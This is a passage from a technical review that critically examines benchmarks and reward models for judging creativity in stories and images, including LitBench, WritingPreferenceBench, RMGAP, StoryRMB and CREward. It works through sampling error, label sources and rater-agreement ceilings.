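Both versions present the study as confirmation that the reward model works on new machine-written stories, but the evidence is weak. The study collected 10 to 13 judgments on each of 40 pairs, or 400 to 520 in total. If all were independent, the 95% interval around 56.4% would be about 52% to 61%. But judgments of the same pair are probably correlated, because everyone reads the same two stories. A correlation of just 0.1 would widen the interval to about 50% to 63%, which extends down to chance.

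The result is even weaker considering how far apart the scores were. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 64 are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, roughly four times the average gap between two randomly chosen stories. GRPO also has to rank ordinary rollouts, whose scores are much closer together, and agreement on those would probably be lower.

The drop from 78% to 56.4% may be smaller than it looks, because a LitBench label pools the votes of many readers, whereas the crowd-worker figure counts individual choices. Suppose 56.4% of all readers would prefer the higher-scoring story in every pair. The reward model would then have picked the more popular story all 40 times, even though nearly half of the individual choices went against it. Alternatively, readers might be unanimous about every pair, and the reward model might have picked their favorite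 in about 56% of pairs. The overall percentage would be the same in both cases, but most panels of 11 would split close to 6–5 in the first and every panel would be unanimous in the second.

### Why people often preferred the lower-scoring story

One possible cause is the change from human to machine writing. The reward model learned what separates a popular amateur story from a less popular one, and those differences may matter less among stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In an appendix, Fein and colleagues also test their best reward model on five public benchmarks of writing quality, which contain largely machine-written text. Its accuracy was 47.2%, 47.8%, 50.2%, 53.8% and 66.8% on the five benchmarks, and 52% over all 4,736 comparisons. However, these benchmarks compare edited drafts, so the change in task could also have affected the results.

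The crowd-workers also differed from the Reddit users whose votes trained the reward model. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and they choose which stories to read, while the crowd-workers earned $12 an hour to read what the researchers gave them. Having the same crowd-workers also judge pairs of human-written stories, with similar gaps in reward score, would help separate the effect of the raters from the effect of machine writing. If they agreed with the reward model much more often on those pairs, machine writing would be the more likely problem. If agreement were similar on both kinds of pairs, the cause would more likely be the raters, or the difference between individual choices and pooled votes.

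The stories may also have been too alike, since two related models wrote all 64 for each prompt. To check this, researchers could split each pair's raters into two random halves and see how often the halves prefer the same story. If the halves agree no more often than chance, people have no shared preference for a reward model to predict.

Choosing extremes also picks out the reward model's mistakes. A story can rank first of 64 because it is good, because the model scores it too high, or both. But ordinary errors would not explain agreement as low as 56.4%. If the scores have a correlation of $r$ with readers' average opinion of stories for the same prompt, the top and bottom stories should differ in readers' opinion by about $4.7r$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 2.3, twice the average gap between two random stories. The low agreement therefore suggests a much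 weaker correlation, differences between stories that are too small for readers to care about, or errors concentrated at the extremes, for example if the model gives very high scores to any story with a certain kind of twist.

Testing pairs from the middle of the ranking would help. The reward model should agree with people less often on the 16th story against the 48th than on the first against the last, because the scores are closer. If it agreed more often, its errors would be mainly at the top and bottom of the ranking.

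For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data this requires. They had Llama-3.1-70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two people independently ranked all 16, and a third settled any differences. Several reward models then each picked a favourite, and the researchers compared these picks in pairs by their human rank. Their own model, StoryReward, made the worse pick in fewer than 30% of these comparisons. That figure can't be compared with the 56.4%, because it measures one reward model against another. But with a full human ranking, researchers can also see how far down the list a reward model's favourite falls and whether its errors cluster at the top.

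### What the votes measure

A reward model that predicted Reddit votes perfectly would still not match human judgments of creativity perfectly. Reddit voters aren't asked to rate creativity, as Amabile's judges were, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics, posting time and the author's reputation can all affect votes.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much some of these influences matter. They trained a model to predict which r/WritingPrompts stories had high vote counts and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-vote story above a randomly chosen low-vote one (chance is 0.5). The model's AUC was 0.79, but it fell towards 0.73 when they removed the effects of features unrelated to writing quality, so about a fifth of the model's advantage over chance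 came from such features. That estimate depends on which features count as unrelated, which they decided partly with a language model.

They also tested how much of the voters' taste written criteria could capture, such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud. A model that used the 144 best criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, so its advantage over chance was about 57% of the text-trained model's. When the two models chose different stories for the same prompt, the voters' favourite was the text-trained model's choice 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. These results support learning from votes instead of writing a checklist, as Singh and colleagues did. They don't show that the part missing from the checklist is creativity, because community taste can be hard to put into words for other reasons.

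Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what voters preferred. Winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Losing stories did not typically contain grammatical errors. An earlier project, *StoryER* (2022), compared upvotes with people's ratings of separate aspects of stories and found that no single aspect dominated.

A twist fits the surprise part of the definition of creativity, but other preferences have little to do with creativity. Fein and colleagues also extracted 32 features from the pairs and used them to predict the winner with 61.2% accuracy. Among the representative features they list, introspection, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight of those listed, and it counted against the story. If the reward model learned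 the same pattern, training on its scores would push a policy away from first-person stories, however original they were.

### Newer reward models on the same test

None of the later reward models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested in October 2026 for *EnGRICH* reached 78% on LitBench. EnGRICH is a method for training generative reward models that write a critique before choosing between two responses. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, and rewarding the choice alone would reinforce those reasons. EnGRICH therefore uses a second model, trained on human critiques, to list the points a good critique should cover and check whether the reward model covered them. A wrong choice earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus a bonus for the quality of the critique.

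Li, Wang and colleagues judged each LitBench pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also tested 1,959 writing comparisons from LM Arena, which is one of the five benchmarks in Fein and colleagues' appendix. This makes it possible to put the LitBench model beside the newer ones on both tests, although the two teams ran their evaluations separately:

| Reward model | LitBench | LM Arena writing pairs |
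|---|---|---|
| LitBench Bradley-Terry model (Llama-8B) | 78% | 53.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| EnGRICH (Gemma3-12B) | 69.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemma3-12B, standard preference training | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, no further training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| EnGRICH (Qwen3-4B) | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| UniRRM-14B | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| CE-RM-4B | 57.4% | 52.8% |

The LitBench model is well ahead on Reddit stories but close to the bottom on the LM Arena pairs. EnGRICH reaches 65% on those pairs, so they contain differences that people notice, and the LitBench model mostly misses them. This supports the view that what the model learned from Reddit transfers poorly, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to the different writing and how much to the different raters.

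EnGRICH may score lower on LitBench because only 6,000 of its 60,000 training pairs came from LitBench, and because it writes a critique first, which lowered accuracy in Fein and colleagues' experiments. On Gemma3-12B, it beat standard preference training by only a quarter of a point on LitBench, well within sampling error, so the human critiques added little there.

A good general reward model is not necessarily a good judge of stories. In Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison, UniRRM-14B had the highest average over the seven benchmarks but scored only 63.1% on LitBench. Of the six public models they tested, UltraRM-13B had the lowest average but the highest LitBench score.

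Xia and colleagues built a separate test, mostly from machine-written stories, in which a reward model must find the preferred story among four. Random guessing would score 25%, and the scores aren't comparable with LitBench's. The best existing model, GPT-4o, reached 66.3%, while StoryReward reached 75.0% when built on Qwen3-8B but only 61.4% when built on Llama-3.1-8B. Existing models did worse when the preferred story was by a person and the alternatives were by machines, so training a policy on such a reward could move its stories further from human writing. The labels for the machine-written stories came partly from four language models, which ranked the stories before people checked the rankings or, where the models strongly disagreed, replaced them.

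Li, Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to train a small policy for 100 steps. The policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 15.2 to 21.4. A policy trained with a reward model that had learned only from correct choices scored 19.2. GPT-5.5 graded the outputs and there were no human raters, so the gain could partly reflect overoptimisation.

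## Writing pairs matched for correctness and length: WritingPreferenceBench

Reddit votes partly reflect when an author posted a story and who the author is. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which uses the preferences of trained annotators instead. The benchmark, a project of ByteDance's Seed team and the open research community M-A-P, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. A reward model that writes out its reasoning matched the annotators' preferences on 81.8% of the English pairs, while models that give each text a single number averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. By contrast, written reasoning had lowered accuracy on LitBench.

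### From annotators' scores to pairs

Both texts in a pair respond to the same request, such as one for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator that no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. Ying and colleagues filtered out texts with grammatical or factual errors so that a scorer could not find the better text by spotting mistakes. The requests fall into 51 categories within eight genres, and many are for non-literary texts such as meeting minutes, product manuals and marketing emails.

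Four annotators scored the English texts and seven scored the Chinese. They first trained for eight hours, partly by discussing 50 practice examples. On their scale, a 0 is unusable, a 1 is formulaic or flawed, a 2 is competent but predictable, and a 3 is creative and good enough to publish. Amabile's judges had no training and were given no definition of creativity. Training probably raises agreement, but some of that agreement will come from learning the same rubric. The rubric also covers structure, pacing and whether the text does what the request asked, so a score of 3 reflects more than originality.

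A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first rule can only remove pairs that at least one annotator scored as equal, because three annotators who all have a preference must split 3–0 or 2–1. Three people choosing at random would each agree with the group's majority 75% of the time on average.

The score gap is the stricter rule. In the remaining English pairs, the preferred texts average 2.91 and the others 1.60, and in Chinese the averages are 2.56 and 1.12. The filtering removed most pairs that annotators disputed or found about equal, so people agree more on this set than they would on the full pool, and models probably do too. Accuracy on ordinary rollouts, which are often closer in quality, could be well below the figures here.

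The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the description suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians, which a few very long texts affect less, are 962 and 792. In Chinese the gap is smaller, with medians of 1,341 and 1,219. Ying and colleagues interpret the wide range of lengths among preferred texts as a mark of creativity, but it could also raise the accuracy of a scorer that gives longer texts higher scores. The results include no baseline for always choosing the longer text, a rule that was right 65% of the time in the LitBench data before balancing.

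### One strong generative model

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 prompted judges:

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| *Bradley-Terry-style models* | | |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Average of the four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| *Generative reward models* | | |
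| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Average of the three | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| *Average of 14 prompted judges* | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Sampling error for a single model is about ±3 percentage points in English and ±4 in Chinese. The headline 52.7% is the average over both languages, and the same average for the prompted judges is 53.9%.

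The 81.8% figure is the best generative model's score, while 52.7% is the average for the other kind of model. On average, the generative models lead by about 15 points in English and 9 in Chinese, mostly because of one model. In English, the non-generative RM-Mistral-7B does as well as the 14-billion-parameter generative model and better than RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B.

Reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8%, because two generative models of the same size both write out their reasoning but score 25 points apart. They started from different language models. All three generative models come from one project, RM-R1, so they are a narrow sample of their type. The other group has a different problem, because it includes AceMath-7B, which was built to score mathematics.

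The best model's figures are also in some doubt. Ying and colleagues report 73.3% for it in Chinese in their table and on the project's website, but the text of the paper gives the best generative result in Chinese as 64.5%. The discussion puts the top reward model across both languages at 62.5%, which fits the 14B model, not the best one. They may have updated the table without revising the text. An independent rerun of this model would be useful because so much of the conclusion depends on it.

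The prompted judges' accuracy in English ranged from 46.4% for Qwen-3-235B to 68.7% for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro. Among these judges, reasoning had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1%. So the benchmark's results don't support a general rule that reasoning improves judgments of writing. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

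Ying and colleagues also don't report showing each pair in both orders, as Fein and colleagues did. A preference for one position could therefore have raised or lowered the scores of the judges and generative models, but not those of the Bradley-Terry models.

### What eleven pairs of poems can show

Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varies widely between genres. AceMath-7B matched the annotators' preferences on 61.5% of the Chinese role-play pairs but only 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reached 81.8% on the same poetry pairs. They describe such drops as catastrophic failures and conclude that the models rely on heuristics specific to each genre.

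The paper describes a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but its Chinese poetry scores imply only 11. For 20 of the 21 models, the score is a whole number of elevenths, such as 18.2% (2 of 11), 54.5% (6 of 11) or 81.8% (9 of 11). With 22 pairs, about half the scores would be odd numbers of twenty-seconds, such as 59.1% (13 of 22), but none is. The same reasoning gives 11 pairs for Chinese scripts and 13 for role-play, and the implied counts for all eight Chinese genres add up to exactly 600.

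A score of 2 out of 11 leaves a very wide range of possible true accuracies. The upper end of the 95% interval is the accuracy $p$ at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting two or fewer pairs right:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}p^k(1-p)^{11-k} = 0.025$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.52. The lower end, where two or more correct would be equally surprising, is about 0.02. AceMath's true accuracy on Chinese poetry could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 52%. For 9 out of 11, the interval is 48% to 98%. Both intervals include 50%, so either score could be due to chance.

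The typical variation between genres can be checked in the same way. If a model guessed on every pair, its accuracy in a genre with $n_g$ pairs would have a variance of $0.25/n_g$. Averaging over the eight Chinese genres gives the spread to expect from chance alone:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8}\frac{0.25}{n_g}} \approx 0.099$$

That is a standard deviation of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the three smallest genres. Ying and colleagues report standard deviations of 11.2, 9.1, 8.2 and 11.3 for the four Bradley-Terry models in Chinese, which also average about 10, so chance alone could produce this much variation. In English, where the three smallest genres have 23 to 29 pairs each, guessing would give about 7 points. The reported figures run from 7.3 to 12.4, so some of the English variation is probably real.

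The larger genres provide better evidence. On Chinese promotional writing, with more than 100 pairs, all 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, averaging 37.5%. On Chinese fiction they averaged 65.7%. That difference is too large and consistent to be sampling error. But in English the order reverses, with 59.6% on promotional writing and 53.2% on fiction, so promotional writing isn't harder to judge in general. The cause could be the particular texts or the annotators, who were different for the two languages.

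The judges appear to do even worse on English scripts, averaging 32%. However, there are only 23 such pairs, and all 14 judges were tested on the same pairs, so their results are not 14 independent tests.

If a judge really is right only 37.5% of the time on promotional writing, using it for GRPO training would, on balance, push the policy away from the promotional texts that people prefer, even if the judge's overall accuracy were good.

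### A duplicated row and the question of size

Ying and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are not better judges of writing, citing the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which did not beat the 8-billion one. But the 27B model's English results match AceMath-7B's to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, in the average and in the standard deviation, and are within a point in the remaining genre. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match this closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The project's website also gives 46.8% for both.

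If the copied row is the Skywork one, the 27B model's English score is unknown. In Chinese, the 27B model scored 51.2% and the 8B model 52.0%, a difference well within sampling error. The two also started from different language models, so they differ in more than size. The conclusion may still be right. Xia and colleagues tested version 0.2 of the same two models on StoryRMB, their four-story benchmark, where the larger scored 32.7% and the smaller 31.0%.

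The duplicate also affects the claim that three of the four Bradley-Terry models fall below 50% in their weaker language. The table shows only two that do, the two with matching rows.

Ying and colleagues report that accuracy varied less across genres for the 14B generative model than for the 7B one, with the standard deviation falling from 9.8 to 5.5. But this compares the smaller model's figure for Chinese with the larger model's figure for English. Within Chinese, the standard deviation rose from 9.8 to 13.2, and within English it fell from 7.2 to 5.5. The smallest genres have so few pairs that neither change is good evidence about the effect of model size.

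### RMGAP: one request, four styles

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a later benchmark, differs from WritingPreferenceBench in testing whether a reward model can identify the kind of response a particular user wants. On writing, Bradley-Terry models, which the paper calls scalar models, did better than generative ones, so the earlier ranking seems to be reversed.

For each of 1,097 requests, 253 of them for writing, language models wrote four responses that deliberately differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best fit. For example, among the responses explaining armed robbery, a terse, formal definition goes with a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model is right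 if it scores the intended response higher than one of the others.

The preference labels come from how the prompt was constructed, not from readers' choices. Two language models checked the result, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. A reward model could do well by matching tone and length to the prompt, even if it couldn't tell an original story from a dull one. Some of the writing requests come from WritingPreferenceBench, so the two benchmarks differ more in the abilities they test than in subject matter.

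On the writing requests, the best Bradley-Terry model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 67.7%. The best generative scorer, the much larger Qwen3-235B, reached 65.6% by ranking all four responses at once. With only 253 requests, this two-point lead could be due to chance.

The averages are further apart, at 62.4% for eight Bradley-Terry models and 50.5% for 14 generative set-ups, but much of the gap comes from the scoring method. In five of the 14, the model rates each response separately from 1 to 10, and a tie counts as an error. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 21.3% this way, which more likely reflects ties than a strong preference for the wrong response. Without these five set-ups, the generative average is 58.4%.

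Zhou and Li also measured whether a scorer's ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded, which WritingPreferenceBench does not measure. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and a ranking counts as consistent only if all four responses are in the same order under all three wordings. On writing, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was consistent 55.3% of the time and Qwen3-235B 10.3%, although the two were almost equally accurate. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each ranking by Qwen3-235B, so some of its inconsistency may come from the response order rather than the wording. Either cause would be a problem during training, because GRPO would reinforce different stories depending on an irrelevant detail.

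### StoryRMB: a reward model trained for stories

Xia and colleagues tested eight existing reward models that give each story a single score. On StoryRMB's 1,133 tests, these models averaged 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while five prompted language models averaged 52.7%. StoryReward also gives each story a score, but its Qwen3-8B version reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the same language model when prompted. On the 292 tests that depended mainly on creativity, it reached 78.8%.

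Xia and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 pairs, which they made in four ways. For about 6,000, they paired human-written stories from the Chinese website Douban and marked the one with more readers as preferred. For about 30,000, a language model rewrote a human story with a deliberate flaw, such as a weaker ending, and they marked the original as preferred. Another 10,000 pairs contain two machine-written continuations, only one of which came from a model that could see how the human author had continued. For the rest, more than half of the total, one language model wrote two stories and another chose the better one.

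These choices could teach a reward model things other than creativity. Each rewritten pair contrasts a human story with a machine's version, so a reward model could learn to recognise machine writing, which doesn't help when every rollout is machine-written. Xia and colleagues checked only 20 samples to confirm that the human originals were better, and did the same for the guided continuations. A language model did the choosing in the largest group of pairs, so a reward model trained on them learns that model's preferences.

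### Why the benchmarks disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the word "generative". The RM-R1 models on WritingPreferenceBench are trained reward models. The generative scorers on RMGAP and StoryRMB are ordinary language models with instructions for scoring, or, in some of the RMGAP set-ups, with a formula that turns their word probabilities into a score. They are much closer to prompted judges. Separating the two changes the comparison:

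| | WritingPreferenceBench | RMGAP, writing | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Better of two texts | Response that fits the prompt | Best of four stories |
| Source of labels | Trained annotators | Prompts written to fit a response | Language models, then people |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Existing Bradley-Terry-style models, average | 52.7% | 62.4% | 27.9% |
| Untrained language models, average | 53.9% | 58.4%, without 1–10 ratings | 52.7% |
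| Trained generative models, average | 67.0% English, 62.1% Chinese | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither Zhou and Li nor Xia and colleagues tested a trained generative reward model, so their results don't contradict the 81.8% or show whether it would hold elsewhere.

Untrained language models probably did so well on StoryRMB because most of its labels began as rankings by language models, which gives an advantage to judges that share those preferences. On WritingPreferenceBench, where people scored the texts from the start, similar judges did little better than guessing.

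The ranking of reward models can also change with the task. RM-Mistral-7B beats Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 62.6% to 53.1% on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, but Skywork leads by 63.5% to 50.4% on RMGAP's writing requests. Sensitivity to the style a prompt asks for may be a separate skill from recognising the better of two texts. But RM-Mistral scored within about a point of 50% in all four of RMGAP's domains, including safety and reasoning, and a fault in how it was run could also explain those scores.

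Training data may have a larger effect than whether a model outputs a number or an argument. On StoryRMB, StoryReward did far better than general-purpose reward models that also output a number. Fein and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model likewise did well on LitBench after training on LitBench pairs. In both cases the training and test data shared sources, which makes the gains look more general than they are. The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.3% before training, and after training on the same 100,000 pairs it still scored well below the Qwen3-8B version.

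Testing the effect of written reasoning requires holding these other factors constant. For RM-R1's 81.8% score, that would mean training a Bradley-Terry model from Qwen2.5-7B on the same preference data, then running both models on WritingPreferenceBench with each pair in both orders. If the Bradley-Terry model also scored around 80%, the data and starting model would explain RM-R1's result. Fein and colleagues came closer to this test than any of the three benchmarks, and *Rewarding Creativity* makes its own comparison for story continuations.

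## Image creativity: a reward model compared with five design experts

A chair in a picture can be unusual in its shape, its material, or its colours and patterns. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that scores these qualities separately, as *geometry*, *material* and *texture*, and also scores overall creativity. All its training labels came from another AI model. People took part only in the test, where five designers ranked small sets of images. *CREward* came out as a preprint in November 2025 and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

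### Training on Gemma's choices

Han and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write prompts such as "a chair with creative knitted wool material" and gave them to five image generators, which produced images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. Gemma 3, an open Google model that reads images as well as text, then compared 5,000 pairs of images, 1,000 per object, and chose the more creative image on each of the four scores. CREward learned from these choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, and it agrees with Gemma on 78% to 82% of the test pairs.

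Gemma could score images directly, but it needs about 46 GB of graphics memory. CREward, which was trained on Gemma's choices, is a small network that turns the output of a frozen image encoder into four numbers. Han and colleagues tried five encoders and kept SigLIP, which reproduced Gemma's choices best. SigLIP is also the encoder inside Gemma 3, so CREward and Gemma probably have some of the same weaknesses.

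Labels from a model are cheap, but they include the model's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 5,000 pairs, but consistent ones remain. *PosterReward*, a reward model for graphic design, uses 70,000 preferences based on the consensus of several models. Using several models reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes, but not of the mistakes they share.

### The designers' test

For each object, Han and colleagues hand-picked 20 images to cover a range of creativity and added five plain ones from prompts such as "a chair". They drew 100 pairs from these 25 images so that each image appeared eight times. The designers ranged from PhD students to practitioners with nine years in industry. For each pair and each of the four scores, they chose the more creative image or called a tie. An image's win rate is the share of its eight appearances that it won, and the images were ranked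 by win rate. The models followed the same procedure.

The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over the five objects. The first row compares the designers with one another, and the other rows compare each scorer with the designers' average:

| | Geometry | Material | Texture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two designers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| CREward | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
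| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Surprise, an earlier creativity metric | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

CREward agreed with the designers more closely than Gemma did in every column, even though it was trained on Gemma's labels. This may be because random mistakes cancel out over many verdicts. Gemma's ranking of each object rests on 100 separate verdicts, while CREward's reflects what thousands of verdicts have in common. The difference in agreement is small for geometry, though, which seems to matter most to people. The designers' geometry rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with their overall rankings, compared with 0.65 for material and 0.58 for texture.

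These figures are rough, since with five sets of 25 images, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.70. Han and colleagues also used the designers' rankings to choose the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma over a smaller one, so the test isn't fully independent of the training.

The plain images probably raise every figure in the table. Suppose two people both put the five plain images last and order the other 20 at random. The plain images then have an average rank of 3 and the others 15.5, around an overall average of 13. The expected Spearman correlation is the share of the variation in ranks that comes from this split:

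$$\frac{5 \times 10^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2}{1300} = \frac{625}{1300} \approx 0.48$$

Here 1,300 is the sum of squared deviations for the ranks 1 to 25. Recognising a plain chair could therefore be enough for a correlation of 0.48, slightly above the designers' 0.46 on texture. Han and colleagues report no correlations for the 20 creative images alone. Those would be more relevant to training, where a reward model has to rank creative attempts against each other.

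### Why a model can match the average so well

On texture, CREward's correlation with the five designers' average is 0.76, while the correlation between two individual designers is only 0.46. Averaging five rankings partly cancels the designers' personal quirks, but a comparison of two designers is affected by the quirks of both, so the higher figure doesn't mean that CREward judges texture better than a designer does.

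To see how much this matters, suppose that designer $j$ gives image $i$ the score

$$x_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ is the view that all the designers share and $e_{ij}$ is that designer's own deviation. Assume that the deviations are independent of $t$ and of one another, and scale the scores so that their variance is 1. Two designers have only $t$ in common, so the correlation between them, $\rho$, equals the variance of $t$. The deviations have the remaining variance, $1-\rho$.

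Averaging $k$ designers leaves $t$ unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. The average therefore has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/k$. A perfect model would output $t$ exactly, and its covariance with the average would be $\rho$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation a model can expect to reach:

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

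With five designers and $\rho = 0.46$, the ceiling for texture is $\sqrt{2.30/2.84}$, or about 0.90. For geometry, with $\rho = 0.71$, it is $\sqrt{3.55/3.84}$, or about 0.96.

The fraction under the last root is the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average. For the students' poem ratings described in the background section, it predicts that Cronbach's alpha would rise from 0.53 with ten raters to 0.92 with 106, close to the actual 0.94.

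A fairer human comparison for CREward would be a sixth designer, whose ranking would face the same average of five. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the agreement expected from a typical rater and from a model without any rater noise. The sixth designer's own deviation multiplies the ceiling by another $\sqrt{\rho}$:

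| Expected correlation with the five designers' average | Geometry | Material | Texture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth designer | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| A perfect model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

By this standard, CREward does about as well as a designer on material and better on texture, but clearly worse on geometry and overall creativity. Gemini matches a designer on geometry and material. Dividing CREward's correlations by the ceilings gives 0.61 for geometry and 0.84 for texture, which estimate how closely it follows the designers' shared view.

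The ceiling can be much lower when raters agree less. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), single ratings of images had a reliability of 0.138. Even with an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling was about 0.74.

### What the ceiling assumes

The formula applies to Pearson correlations, but Han and colleagues used rank correlations based on win rates, and one designer's win rate can take only nine values. The figures 0.90 and 0.96 are therefore approximations. In a sample of 25 images, a model could also exceed its ceiling by chance.

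The designers' deviations may not be independent either. If they all judged the same 100 pairs, an image that happened to face strong opponents would have lost more often with every designer. Plain win rates ignore opponents' strength, a weakness that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. Sharing pairs would make the designers seem to agree more, which would raise $\rho$ and the ceiling, and it could raise the models' correlations too.

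Another assumption is that every image is equally hard to judge. Designers probably agree more about plain chairs than about strange ones. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for ratings whose noise varies from item to item.

The formula also assumes that the model's scores have no noise. This is reasonable for CREward, which gives an image the same score every time, but less so for Gemini, whose judgments may change between runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) lowers the ceiling further by multiplying it by the square root of the model's reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) treats such a ceiling as context that depends on assumptions like these, not as a universal limit.

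### Score distributions for images nobody rated

Han and colleagues used CREward to compare image generators. They gave 100 creative prompts to the five generators that had produced the training images and showed the distribution of scores in violin plots. Hunyuan-DiT scored highest on all types of creativity and Flux-schnell scored lowest. They also compared two methods for making generators more creative, ConceptLab and C3. ConceptLab had the highest material and texture scores. C3 generally scored above the unmodified generators, but it gained little or nothing on geometry for some of them.

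A violin plot can show whether a higher average comes from the whole distribution moving up or from a long upper tail, and whether two generators overlap so much that the difference between their averages hardly matters. Nobody rated these images, so the plots show only how CREward scores the generators. A one-point gap might be obvious to a viewer or too small to notice.

The highest-scoring images, like the top-scoring LitBench stories, may be very creative or merely overrated. Han and colleagues acknowledge that CREward emphasises novelty over value and may give high scores to semantically weak images. They suggest pairing it with a second model that checks value.

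Han and colleagues connect Flux-schnell's low scores with the tendency of fast, distilled generators like it to trade diversity for fidelity. But CREward scores each image separately, so its scores can't measure how varied a generator's images are.

### Selecting images and steering the generator

To demonstrate that CREward can pick out promising images, Han and colleagues gave a professional industrial designer the 30 highest-scoring of 1,500 images for each type of creativity. The designer sketched a handbag and a vase based on some of them. The demonstration did not include a comparison with 30 random images, so it is unclear whether the scores helped.

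The top 2% of a normal distribution averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the geometry score has a correlation of 0.61 with designers' shared view, the images it ranks in the top 2% should in principle be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average in that view. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the 0.61 comes from sets that Han and colleagues chose to vary widely, with plain images included.

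In another demonstration, Han and colleagues ranked 100 prompts by the single best score among 50 images for each prompt. A prompt can therefore rank high because of one lucky image, or one that CREward scores too highly. They show examples from the top and bottom of the ranking but did not have anyone rate them.

They also used CREward to change a generator. They trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA) for each type of creativity and left the original model frozen. Unlike GRPO, this method does not compare rollouts. CREward is differentiable, so training can calculate which changes to the image would raise its score and adjust the added weights accordingly. The loss is

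$$\mathcal{L} = -f(\hat{x}_0) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $f(\hat{x}_0)$ is CREward's score for an estimate of the finished image. The second term measures how well the generator still does its original job of predicting the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy image, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 it acts as a brake. After training, users can adjust the strength of the added weights like a slider.

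Han and colleagues tested the sliders on 20 new objects, including teapots and umbrellas, and compared them with prompts that asked for a creative shape, material or pattern. For geometry, the prompts scored high and changed the object less than the sliders. For material, the prompts scored slightly higher than the sliders but changed the object much more. The sliders did best on texture, where Gemma ranked nearly all the steered images above the originals.

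No person judged these results. The measures were CREward's score, Gemma's preference and the distance from the original image in SigLIP's features. None of the three is independent of the reward, because CREward's labels came from Gemma and its image features come from SigLIP. Singh and colleagues acknowledged the same circularity in their creativity grader. The five designers could have provided an independent check by comparing steered and original images without knowing which was which.

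### Whose taste is the average?

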